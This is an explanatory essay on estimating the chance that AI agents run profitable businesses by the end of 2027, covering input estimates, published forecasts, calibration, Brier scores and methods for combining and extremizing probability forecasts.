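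If the price of computing keeps falling 13-fold a year and the agents use no more of it, the $430 of computing would cost about $78 eight months from now, around the middle of a qualifying trial. If the agents also sold to 4% of the people who click on their advertisements instead of 1.7%, revenue would rise to about $330 per business, or 78 cents for each dollar of cost. Faisal gives 4% as typical for businesses run by people.

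The remaining 22 cents could come from dropping advertisements that don't sell, returning customers, or paying for the website only once. Six months gives an agent enough time for all three. But both assumptions are favorable, and agents have so far used more computing as they improved. A profit factor of 30% is therefore plausible, while 12% seems too pessimistic and 60% too optimistic.

### Adjusting for past errors only once

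Broad panels have mostly underestimated AI, and the typical benchmark gain was about 1.6 times what they forecast. This doesn't justify raising every number in the table. The trend forecaster already assumes that fast progress will continue, so correcting for past underestimates would count the same evidence twice. The trial factor depends on organisations' decisions rather than AI's abilities. Profit depends partly on competitors and prices, and forecasts of machines doing whole jobs commercially have often been too early.

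The remaining estimate to adjust is the middle forecaster's 60% for customers. Suppose this forecaster gives today's agents a 30% chance and expects the models of 2027 to raise it to 60%. The log-odds then rise by 1.25, from −0.85 to 0.41. Multiplying this gain by 1.6 raises the final log-odds to 1.16, which is a probability of 76%. The probability of a "yes" then rises from 8% to about 10%.

Another way to allow for past underestimates is to give the trend forecaster some weight. Weights of 30% for slow adoption, 50% for the middle and 20% for current trends give a probability of about 11%. Adjusting the 60% as well would be double counting, because the weight on current trends already reflects the possibility that AI will again improve faster than expected.

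A forecaster's own record is better evidence of how to correct their forecasts than a panel's record is. Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark in AI Digest's 2025 survey except FrontierMath. Applying the panels' correction to her benchmark forecasts would have made most of them worse.

The failures in real-money trials should also count only once. They are the main reason the customers and profit inputs are not higher, and the 7% base rate comes from the same failures, so multiplying the result by that rate would make it far too low.

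### Which input matters most

The profit factor moves the answer most. The table starts from the middle forecaster's original 8% and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Slow-adoption value | Current-trends value |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 4.5% | 11.7% |
| Customers | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| Profit | 3.2% | 16.2% |

Because the answer is a product of the inputs, each input's effect depends on the ratio between its highest and lowest values. The customers input ranges over 45 percentage points and the trial input over 40, and neither changes the answer by more than a factor of 2.6. The profit input has a similar range, 48 points, but changes the answer by a factor of five because its lowest value is much lower.

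Much of the doubt about profit comes from computing costs, which made up nearly nine-tenths of what Bottleneck Labs' seven agents spent. If the question excluded those costs, the middle forecaster might raise the profit factor from 30% to 50%, which would raise the overall probability from 8% to 13.5%. A research group could therefore reduce the uncertainty by publishing the computing bill for a trial it has already run.

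### An easier event and a harder one

A much easier milestone would be one documented business that an AI agent runs for a year at a net profit. That year would have to begin by 1 January 2027 to finish by the end of 2027, so the business must already exist or open within weeks.

The vending machines in Anthropic's offices are the best candidate. According to technews, Andon Labs says the best models became able to run such a machine at a profit at the end of 2025. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become slightly boring. The middle forecaster might give 80% to a full year in which sales exceed ordinary costs, 60% to published accounts that still show a profit after computing and Andon Labs' own labor, and 60% to a judge accepting the machines as autonomous. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 29%.

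Other businesses might also qualify. If 200 small businesses run by agents each have a 0.2% chance of a documented year of profit, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.998^200, or 33%. Either route would be enough, so the combined probability is 1 − 0.71 × 0.67, or about 52%. Both the number of businesses and the 0.2% are guesses, and agents built on the same few models don't succeed or fail independently. Still, the easier event is about five times as likely as the 2027 question, mainly because it needs only one success and no new trial.

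If trading counted, the easier event would be close to certain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a trader's AI turned $35 into almost $2 million in seven months. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the market *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio* stood at 88% for the end of 2026. But only 13 people had traded on it, and its creator is an AI agent that bets on such markets.

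Suleyman's test is far harder to pass. The middle forecaster might give a 40% chance that someone hands an agent about $100,000 for an online business and reports the result by the end of 2027, a 50% chance that the agent then makes any profit, and a 5% chance that a profitable agent reaches $1 million within a few months. Multiplying these gives 1%. The trend forecaster's inputs might be 60%, 80% and 15%, which give 7%. Better agents would help less here than on the 2027 question, because a tenfold gain in a few months also takes an unusually good product and a lot of luck.

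### Published estimates

No published forecast gives the probability that AI agents will be reliably profitable by the end of 2027, and the closest ones concern a single success. Of these, Suleyman's test has the longest forecast record. In October 2024, Metaculus put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 16.3%, with 57 forecasters. In July 2025 it was 17.8%, with 58 forecasters and a range from 8% to 61%. By November 2025 it had fallen to 13%.

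Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* set a deadline of August 2026 and allowed the AI twelve months to make the money. The AI could hire people, but had to approve their work itself. Another market, Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, gave the AI at most $100 to start with. It also excluded any activity in which someone could deploy many agents and let a few win by luck. This sensible rule would exclude some of the 200 businesses in the easier event.

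Two forecasts concern larger companies. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) considered a firm with at least ten human employees and more than $10 million in annual revenue, where AI systems make most of the day-to-day decisions and have a role like a chief executive's. In *When will the first company with a market cap above the given*, will_aldred (2024) asked Metaculus users when a company openly run by an AI chief executive would first be worth $1 billion.

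| Event | Source | Deadline or median date | Probability | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's test | Metaculus | End of 2029 | 13% | November 2025 | 64 |
| $1 million net income from $100,000 | Manifold | August 2026 | 15% | April 2025 | 11 |
| $10,000 from $100, without trading | Manifold | Start of 2026 | 11% | December 2025 | 52 |
| AI-managed firm with over $10 million in revenue | Ren and Khoja | End of 2028 | 65% | December 2025 | 2 |
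| $1 billion company with an AI chief executive | will_aldred | August 2050 | 50% | September 2025 | 18 |

The 13% for Suleyman's test covers about four years, and no AI passed the test in the first. With a constant hazard rate, the 13% implies about a 4% chance of a pass between December 2026 and the end of 2027. If the hazard rate doubles every year, the chance is about 2%. Both are somewhat above the middle forecaster's 1% and below the trend forecaster's 7%. The Metaculus figure predates all three models in MMM-Bench.

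Markets with few traders can give badly inconsistent forecasts. Manifold gave a 15% chance of a pass within only 16 months. At the same hazard rate, the chance by the end of 2029 would have been about 43%, more than twice what Metaculus gave three months later. Manifold's easier criteria may explain part of the gap, but with 11 traders, one stubborn person could also have set the price. The 11% for earning $10,000 is also oddly high, since the deadline was only weeks away and no success was in sight. Traders earn almost no play money by betting against a long shot, so they may not bother to correct the price.

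The gap between Ren and Khoja's forecast and the date for an AI chief executive is much larger. A valuation of $1 billion is harder to reach than $10 million in revenue, and the word "openly" excludes a company where a human keeps the title and an AI makes the decisions. Even so, 2050 is hard to reconcile with other forecasts on the same site. In July 2026, about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters had a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system. The eighteen people behind the 2050 date may not have updated their guesses. Company law and boards of directors would do little to stop ten small online shops, but they could also delay an AI chief executive by many years.

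At a constant hazard rate, Ren and Khoja's 65% by the end of 2028 implies about 30% for 2027 alone. Their event doesn't require a profit, and an owner's credible statement would settle it. It therefore belongs with the easier event at 52%, and someone could accept their 65% while giving the 2027 question 10%. They have been right about progress so far. They gave a 90% chance that by March 2027 agents would complete software tasks of at least eight hours half the time, and agents reached that level well before then.

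### What should change the estimate

The table starts from the adjusted middle inputs of 45%, 76% and 30%, which give 10%. Each row assumes that nothing else has changed.

| Observation | Inputs that change | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A six-month trial of ten or more new businesses starts by April, with a promise of full accounts | Trial to 85% | 19% |
| No suitable trial is running on 1 July 2027 | Trial to about 1% | Below 1% |
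| A short trial in early 2027 finds most of a model's businesses covering all costs except computing | Customers to 90%, profit to 50% | 20% |
| The best model in such a trial still earns about 41 cents per dollar spent, before computing | Customers to 65%, profit to 18% | 5% |
| Published computing bills are below $200 a month per business | Profit to 42% | 14% |
| Published computing bills are above $2,000 a month per business | Profit to 18% | 6% |
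| A large advertising or payment company bans accounts run by agents | Customers to 35% | 5% |

Several of these could happen together. If a trial starts by April and an earlier short trial has gone well, the inputs become 85%, 90% and 50%, and the estimate rises to 38%. Multiplying the effects is reasonable because the two observations affect different inputs. But a successful short trial and a low computing bill both raise the profit factor, so a forecaster who has raised it for one should raise it less for the other.

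Most news about AI should change the estimate very little. For example, a Remote Labor Index score of 60% in February 2027 would be a record, but it would only match the existing trend line. A profitable quarter at Andon Market would be more surprising, given its rent, but it might add only a percentage point or two because the shop is a single business.

The 15 businesses from MMM-Bench deserve more attention than either. If Andon Labs kept them running, they would reach six months at the end of May 2027, leaving plenty of time to publish the accounts. Researchers could use those accounts to answer the 2027 question without a new trial, although the shops selling Christmas products would first have to switch to other products.

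## What does a forecast of 35% claim, and how can it be checked?

A forecaster who gives the 2027 question 35% thinks "yes" is less likely than "no", but likely enough to plan for. The outcome will show very little about whether 35% was a good forecast. Judging that requires dozens of the same forecaster's predictions, or the reasoning behind this one.

### Belief, betting odds and frequency

A probability of this kind is a degree of belief that depends on what the forecaster knows. An Andon Labs employee who has seen next year's budget might give the 2027 question 70% while an outsider gives it 35%, and neither has made a mistake.

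The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined degrees of belief by prices. If a contract pays $1 for "yes" and nothing for "no", someone who would be equally willing to buy or sell it at 35 cents has a 35% degree of belief in "yes". The equivalent betting odds are 65 to 35 against, or 13 to 7, so a person who backs "yes" stakes $7 to win $13. If seven out of 20 such bets succeed, the backer breaks even, winning $91 on those seven and losing $91 on the other 13.

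Treating probabilities as prices also reveals contradictions between them. A person who gave "yes" 35% and "no" 75% would be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of contracts, one on each answer. Exactly one of them pays $1, so this person loses 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person can avoid one by following the rules of probability, under which 35% for "yes" means 65% for "no".

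Real bets are an imperfect measure of belief, because some people refuse to gamble and a bet can change the event it is about. For example, anyone with a few million dollars bet on "yes" could pay for the required trial, which would cost about $250,000. Philosophers therefore often ask only what price a person considers fair, whether or not they would place the bet.

A forecaster who gives the 2027 question a 35% chance is also claiming that about 35% of all his or her 35% forecasts will come true, whether they cover elections, chip prices or lawsuits. Other people can't observe the forecaster's confidence directly, but they can check this match, called calibration, by counting outcomes. They need many forecasts to do so, because the 2027 question will have only one outcome.

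### Less likely than not

Many people read 35% as "it will not happen". According to the Columbia Journalism Review, researchers found that people who see an election forecast often become more confident that the leading candidate will win. Oleg Urminsky, quoted in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), found with Lucy Shen that people shown probabilities underestimate how close the result will be, though only slightly when the race is close.

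Replacing the number with words can cause the opposite mistake. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the general who wrote the phrase had expected readers to understand it as "not too good".

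An event with a 35% chance is slightly more likely than rolling a five or a six with one die. Whether to prepare for it depends on the costs. Suppose a web-design firm would lose $1 million if agents became reliably profitable and it hadn't prepared, and that preparing would cost $200,000 and prevent the loss. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the probability is above 20%. The firm therefore shouldn't prepare at 10% but should at 35%, even though the preparation will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

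### What one answer reveals

Suppose one forecaster gives the 2027 question a 10% chance of a "yes" and another gives it 35%. A "no" would favor the first forecaster by 0.90/0.65, or about 1.4 to 1, because the first gave that outcome 90% and the second gave it 65%. A "yes" would favor the second by 0.35/0.10, or 3.5 to 1.

| Answer | Brier score for 10% | Brier score for 35% | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
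| "No" | 0.01 | 0.1225 | 1.4 to 1 for the 10% forecast |
| "Yes" | 0.81 | 0.4225 | 3.5 to 1 for the 35% forecast |

Someone who first thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should give the 10% forecast only a 58% chance of being the right one after a "no", and the 35% forecast a 78% chance after a "yes". The Brier scores after a "no" are misleading because the 10% forecast's 0.01 looks twelve times as good as the 35% forecast's 0.1225, although both forecasters thought "no" was the likelier answer.

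Data Skeptic quotes an example of the same imbalance from the statistician Nate Silver. If he had given an earthquake in Seattle a 30% chance when everyone else gave it 1%, and it then struck, it would be unfair to criticize him for having thought it unlikely. The earthquake would favor his forecast over theirs by 30 to 1, while a year without one would favor theirs by only 1.4 to 1.

One outcome is such weak evidence about a forecast that forecasters can get away with choosing a number for reasons other than accuracy. Someone who says 35% can claim credit if the event happens and still point out that it was unlikely if it doesn't. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) warns that incentives may affect how much uncertainty election forecasters express, because the calibration of their forecasts is so hard to evaluate.

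The details of a result are often better evidence about a forecast than the yes-or-no answer. If five out of ten businesses in a published trial made a profit, the answer would be "no", but one more profitable business would have made it "yes". Most people should then have a higher opinion of the 35% forecast.

### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose a critic suspects that the events someone gives 35% really happen half the time. If the true rate is 35%, the number of independent forecasts needed to rule out 50% is

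n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.35 × 0.65)) / (0.50 − 0.35)]² ≈ 85

The 1.96 sets the risk of wrongly ruling out 50% at one in twenty. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of ruling out 50% when the true rate is 35%. With 85 forecasts, the critic should drop the suspicion if 33 or fewer of the events happen.

Larger errors are easier to detect. About 20 forecasts of 35% are enough to rule out a true rate of 10%, while ruling out 40% takes about 740. Few people who write about AI have made even 85 forecasts that anyone can grade. The State of AI Report made 69 predictions in eight years, so at that pace it would take about ten years to reach 85, even if every prediction were a 35% forecast. Testers can reach 85 sooner by counting each 65% forecast of a "yes" as a 35% forecast of a "no". They can also pool forecasts at every level of probability, though a forecaster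 who is accurate at 80% may still be badly wrong at 35%.

A bigger problem is that the formula requires independent outcomes, and many forecasts about AI depend on the same few causes. If the correlation between any two outcomes is r, then n forecasts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, which is quite low, 85 forecasts are worth about nine. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r, or ten.

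Ren and Khoja's 65% forecast for a successful company run mainly by AI is one of 16 they published with deadlines up to the end of 2028. The others cover AI systems that make video games, write legal briefs and work as remote employees. The 16 probabilities average 71%, so about 11 of the events should happen. If the events were independent and the probabilities well calibrated, between 8 and 14 would happen about 95% of the time. But most of the events depend on AI continuing to improve quickly, so 15 might happen if it does, and perhaps only five if progress stalls. Either total could occur even if all 16 probabilities were reasonable, so graders would learn more from forecasts spread over many years and subjects.

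### Do the digits mean anything?

A common objection to a figure like 35% is that the forecaster knows only that the event is "fairly unlikely" and has made up the exact number. Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

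Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few equal bands, rounded every forecast to the middle of its band, and calculated how much the Brier scores worsened. Seven bands resemble a scale of phrases such as "unlikely" and "very likely". Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to verbs like "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true. Because forecasts on the same question are related, they treated each question as a single observation, which reduced their sample from 888,328 forecasts to 380 questions.

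| Average worsening of the Brier score | Seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were already close to zero, so a small change is a large percentage. Much of the loss also came from rounding forecasts of near-certain events. For forecasts between 29% and 42%, rounding to seven bands worsened superforecasters' scores by 7.0% and all forecasters' scores by 2.3%.

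A forecast of 35% falls in that band, but rounding would hardly have changed it because the middle of the band is 35.7%. The loss must have come from moving forecasts such as 30% and 42% to the middle of the band. The results are therefore good evidence that forecasters can tell 30% from 40%, but they don't show whether forecasters can tell 35% from 36%. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 bands, each roughly nine percentage points wide. This ability had little to do with education or skill with numbers. Practice, working in a team and an hour of training in probability seemed to matter more.

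Economists' forecasts offer less support for exact figures. Clements (2021), in *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, found that more than half of their probabilities of a decline in the current quarter were multiples of ten. Forecasters who rounded were less accurate, but his simulations suggest that the rounding itself did little harm. If the true chance is 35%, rounding the forecast to 40% worsens the expected Brier score by only about 1%, from 0.2275 to 0.23.

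Neither study covers questions like the one about 2027. Friedman and colleagues studied forecasts made an average of 76 days before the question closed, and they warn that their data can't show whether precision helps over several years. The end of 2027 is about 13 months away, five times that average. It makes sense to round only the result of a multiplication, since rounding the three inputs first can noticeably change their product. The middle forecaster's adjusted inputs of 45%, 76% and 30% multiply to 10.26%, but the digits after the decimal point are meaningless.

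### How far new evidence would move the figure

Two forecasts can give the same probability but be based on very different evidence. *Ways of describing the “trustworthiness” of probabilities* quotes the philosopher Amanda Askell's example of two coins, one tested with a million tosses and one never tested. Both have a 50% chance of landing heads. If each then lands heads ten times in a row, Laplace's rule of succession raises the tested coin's chance of heads to 50.0005%, assuming half of its earlier tosses were heads. The untested coin's chance rises to 11/12, or 92%, assuming every bias was equally likely at the start.

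New evidence can affect two figures near 35% very differently. One more year of data would barely change the 34.7% ten-year survival rate of American businesses that opened in 2013, but a 35% forecast for the 2027 question would fall almost to zero if no suitable trial had started by July.

Forecasters can check such a number before the answer is known, because today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A forecaster who expects the estimate to rise on average should raise it now. For example, the median forecaster gives a 45% chance that someone runs and publishes a trial. If 85% of the trials that start are published in time, the chance that one starts is 53%. The estimate would rise to about 19% if a trial starts and fall to nearly zero if none does, so today's estimate should be the weighted average, 10%.

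By the same arithmetic, a 35% forecast for the 2027 question implies that even if a published trial is 65% likely, the agents in it have a 54% chance of passing (0.35/0.65 = 0.54). The forecaster who trusted current trends gave them only 48%. Anyone who forecasts 35% should therefore be able to explain why a trial is more than 65% likely, or why the agents are more likely to pass than that forecaster thought.

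Later changes to the forecast provide another check. If a forecaster starts at 35% and updates correctly until the answer is known, the squared changes add up, on average, to 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Someone who goes from 35% to 60%, 25%, 55% and finally 0% has a total of 0.58, more than twice that average. One such total could be bad luck, but a forecaster whose totals are regularly this high is overreacting to news.

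### Stating a range instead

Some philosophers think a single number is the wrong way to express an opinion when the evidence is thin. They use a set of probabilities instead, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares to a committee whose members each have their own probability. The slow-adoption, middle and trend forecasters, with 1%, 8% and 31%, could form such a committee. A person who held all three views at once would buy the $1 contract below 1 cent, sell it above 31 cents, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

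This reflects how little the evidence settles, but a committee with too many members can't learn, a problem Vallinder examines in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. If the committee for an untested coin includes every possible opinion, one member is as sure of tails as if he had already seen a billion of them. Even a thousand heads would barely change his mind, so the committee's range for the chance of heads stays close to 0% to 100%. Bradley (2022) replies in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of committees avoids this problem. For example, if no member starts out more stubborn than someone who has seen ten tosses, 100 heads in a row narrow the range to 91% to 100%.

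Ranges also have practical drawbacks. No answer to the 2027 question could prove a forecast of "20% to 50%" wrong, and the Brier score requires a single number. A range of 1% to 31% doesn't help the web-design firm decide whether the chance is above 20%. A single figure with a note on what would change it is more useful, such as "35%, rising to about 46% if a suitable trial starts and falling to almost nothing if none has started by July." That forecast can be scored, and readers can see how easily it could change.

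### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

The best-known criticism of AI probability estimates concerns existential risk, the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids from the frequency of small ones and the physics of impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, on which experts disagree enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at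 almost zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether someone is good at forecasting very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. A judge would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better average Brier score.

The figure of a trillion is misleading because the average score mixes the rare events with all the others. A judge could look only at the forecasts of 1%. If the true chances are one in a million, about 300 of those forecasts with no event would be enough to reject 1%. But no one has 300 comparable cases for human extinction, so the conclusion about existential risk still holds.

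Alexander had defended such probabilities earlier that year in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He mainly argues that people can't avoid expressing degrees of likelihood, and that numbers do it better than words. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, which may call for different decisions. He also argues that a probability describes how likely each outcome is and isn't meant to describe how much the forecaster knows. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a number can ask the forecaster.

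He also argues that forecasters' probabilities are useful in practice. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, might give a president a 17% chance of being impeached. If their 17% forecasts come true about 17% of the time, an oil trader who relies on them will do better than one who picks numbers at random. The number would be just as useful if we refused to call it a probability. This argument is convincing where forecasters have a track record and weakest for existential risk, where they have none.

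Alexander goes too far when he writes that someone with no knowledge at all should say 50%, because the answer depends on how that person divides up the possibilities. Splitting the 2027 question equally between "yes" and "no" gives "yes" 50%, but splitting it equally among "no trial", "a failed trial" and "a successful trial" gives "yes" 33%. A forecast of 35% could therefore come from months of research or almost none, which is a good reason to ask for the reasoning behind it.

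The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers nobody can justify. They consider forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects more achievable and meaningful.

The 2027 question is of this more achievable kind, and several of their objections don't apply to it. Its answer will be known soon after the deadline. A probability of 35% is also far enough from the extremes that about 20 independent forecasts could distinguish a forecaster whose 35% predictions come true 35% of the time from one whose 35% predictions come true 10% of the time. We can also count similar past events, although they suggest different probabilities.

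Other objections still apply. Nobody has a theory of when agents will become profitable, and multiplying three judgments doesn't provide one. People who believe that AI will change everything are also more likely to publish forecasts about it, so published figures may be too high. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about ambiguous outcomes. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that AI would match humans by 2040, but only because the question defined this by exam results, which they thought meant little. The 2027 question is closer to what people care about because it depends on money from real customers, but they could still dispute what qualifies as a "real business".

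How good a probability has to be also depends on who uses it. A government that banned agents from owning shops because of a 35% forecast would owe the public a justification that no forecaster can yet give. The owner of the web-design firm risks only the firm's money, and has to decide whether to prepare even if all the available forecasts are poor.

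## How much should someone else's 35% change your own estimate?

A reader who gives the 2027 question 10% and hears a forecast of 35% should usually move to between about 11% and 20%. How far to move depends on who made the forecast and how much of the forecaster's evidence the reader already has. If the two people's evidence is entirely separate, the right estimate can be higher than both of theirs.

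### Another forecast as evidence

Another person's probability is evidence, just as a trial result is. Its strength depends on how much more often that person would say 35% when the answer turns out to be "yes" than when it turns out to be "no". If the 35% comes from a well-calibrated Andon Labs employee who has seen the company's plans and knows everything the reader knows, the reader should adopt it. An estimate from someone who has read the same articles as the reader adds much less, though a disagreement may reveal that one of the two has made a mistake.

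A forecaster's good record counts for more if the past questions were similar to this one. Ten years of accurate election forecasts are modest evidence of skill at predicting what AI agents will earn.

People who benefit when others believe a high figure may give one whatever the evidence. Suppose the head of an AI company would say 35% in 90% of cases where the answer turns out to be "yes" and in 80% of cases where it turns out to be "no". Hearing the figure multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, which raises an estimate of 10% to only 11%. An admission that hurts the speaker's business deserves extra weight. Suleyman's company sells agents, so his remark in December 2025 that they didn't really work yet was more informative than a boast would have been.

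### Combining two figures

A simple way to combine two forecasts is to average their log-odds, giving more weight to the better one:

1. The reader's 10% becomes ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20.
2. The other person's 35% becomes ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62.
3. With equal weights, the average is −1.41, which converts back to about 20%.
4. With a quarter of the weight on the 35%, the average is 0.75 × (−2.20) + 0.25 × (−0.62) = −1.80, or about 14%.

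Averaging the probabilities directly gives somewhat higher results.

| Weight on the 35% | Average of log-odds | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 14% | 16% |
| 50% | 20% | 22.5% |
| 75% | 27% | 29% |

The choice of method matters far more when one forecast is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the Andon Labs employee knows that nobody is planning a trial and says 0.1%. With equal weights, the average of log-odds falls to 1%, while the average of probabilities is still 5%. If the employee instead says 0.01%, the average of log-odds falls to 0.3%, but the average of probabilities stays at 5% because it barely reflects how sure the employee is.

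The plain average is exactly right when one of the forecasts is correct and the reader can't tell which. The slow-adoption, middle and trend forecasters are closer to this case because they represent rival views of the world. Averaging their probabilities gives 13%, while averaging their log-odds gives 7%.

Averaging log-odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Someone forecasting "no trial", "a failed trial" and "a successful trial" separately would have to rescale the results to total 100%. A yes-or-no question doesn't have this problem.

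The best evidence for using log-odds comes from practice. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a method of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and found it more accurate than several widely used alternatives. But besides averaging the forecasts, the method also moved the result further from 50%.

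### When to push an average away from 50%

Extremizing means moving an average forecast closer to 0% or 100%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why an average of many forecasts tends to be too cautious. One reason is that errors near the ends of the scale have more room in one direction. If the best available estimate is 95%, a forecaster can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low, so errors pull the average down. The other reason is that sensible people stay closer to 50% because they know they are missing information. If ten people each say 70%, each for a different reason, someone who knew all ten reasons could be much more than 70% sure.

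The correction multiplies the log-odds of the average forecast by a constant, so a constant of 2 turns 70% into about 84%. In data from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, Baron and colleagues found that the best constant was 2.43 for people who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question and 3.08 for the rest. The self-rated experts needed less correction, presumably because they had more of the available information and shaded their forecasts less toward 50%. The correction improved their Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148.

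Applying the experts' constant to the combined 20% on the 2027 question would lower it to 3%, well below both original forecasts. That result is absurd if both people started from a low base rate and found reasons to raise it. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that an average should move away from the base rate, which is often far from 50%. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is bolder there than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

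#### Separate or shared evidence

Even with the right starting point, extremizing is a mistake if the forecasters share their evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two people each see it land heads once. Each correctly gives a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. The combined answer is still 2/3 if they watched the same toss but 4/5 if they watched different tosses, and nobody can tell from the two forecasts alone which answer is right.

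When forecasters share some of their evidence, the plain average of their estimates can even be too extreme. In an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts start at 50% on whether a borrower will default, and each sees the records of two earlier borrowers. One sees two defaults and says 75%, and the other sees one default and says 50%, so the average is 62.5%. If they saw four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted, and Laplace's rule of succession gives 4/6, or 67%. If both experts saw the same defaulting borrower, there were only three borrowers and two defaults, so the rule gives 3/5, or 60%.

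Lichtendahl and colleagues weight the forecasts of two equally well-informed people using r, the correlation between what the two people know. Each forecast gets a weight of 1/(1 + r), and the shared starting point gets 1 − 2/(1 + r). The table applies these weights to log-odds, which is an approximation, and assumes both people started from 7%.

| Correlation | Weight on each forecast | Weight on the starting point | Result of combining 10% and 35% |
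|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 20% |

The starting point has a negative weight because both forecasts include the 7%, so adding them counts it twice, and subtracting it once corrects this. If the two people's evidence is entirely separate, the result is above 35% because each has found independent reasons to go above 7%.

Two people who follow AI are unlikely to be in the top row, because they have probably both read about Andon Labs' trials, the Remote Labor Index and the METR chart. AI forecasters may also be overconfident, as most of Carlini's readers were, which would call for a correction in the opposite direction.

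A reader who doesn't know how much two experts' evidence overlaps loses little by simply averaging their estimates, without then moving the average away from the base rate. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) compares methods by their worst case, assuming that each new piece of information adds less than the one before. With two experts, trusting one at random guarantees 50% of the improvement over the base rate that someone with all their information could achieve. Averaging guarantees 71%, and averaging and then moving away from a known base rate guarantees 76%.

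### Forecasters who rely on one another

Agreement among many people is much less informative if they share their sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, and that each added source can contribute much less than the one before. If ten forecasters are equally good and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, the ten together are only about as informative as 1.8 independent forecasters.

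AI forecasters often rely on the same people. In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums said whose AI timelines they relied on most, and the most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra. An error in Cotra's forecast would carry over to many others that seem independent, so five people who each repeat her figure should count as one source.

Forecasters can help by explaining where their numbers come from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests saying when a figure is someone else's or comes from half an hour with someone else's model. In a note published with *Broad timelines*, one forecaster says he usually gives a public figure close to what he would believe without deferring to others. This stops people from copying a number that is itself partly copied, but it means his public figure differs slightly from the one he would act on.

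### Experts, superforecasters, company leaders and markets

Answering the 2027 question requires knowledge of agents, small online businesses and research groups' plans, and few people have all three. An AI researcher may know what next spring's models will be able to do but not what an ad click costs. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave higher probabilities to the surprising results than superforecasters did, so their views on agents' abilities deserve more weight.

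Superforecasters are more useful for judging whether anyone will finish and publish a six-month trial by a fixed date, a question similar to those they are known for. Since they have usually been too cautious about AI, a 35% estimate from them would also be stronger evidence than the same estimate from an enthusiast.

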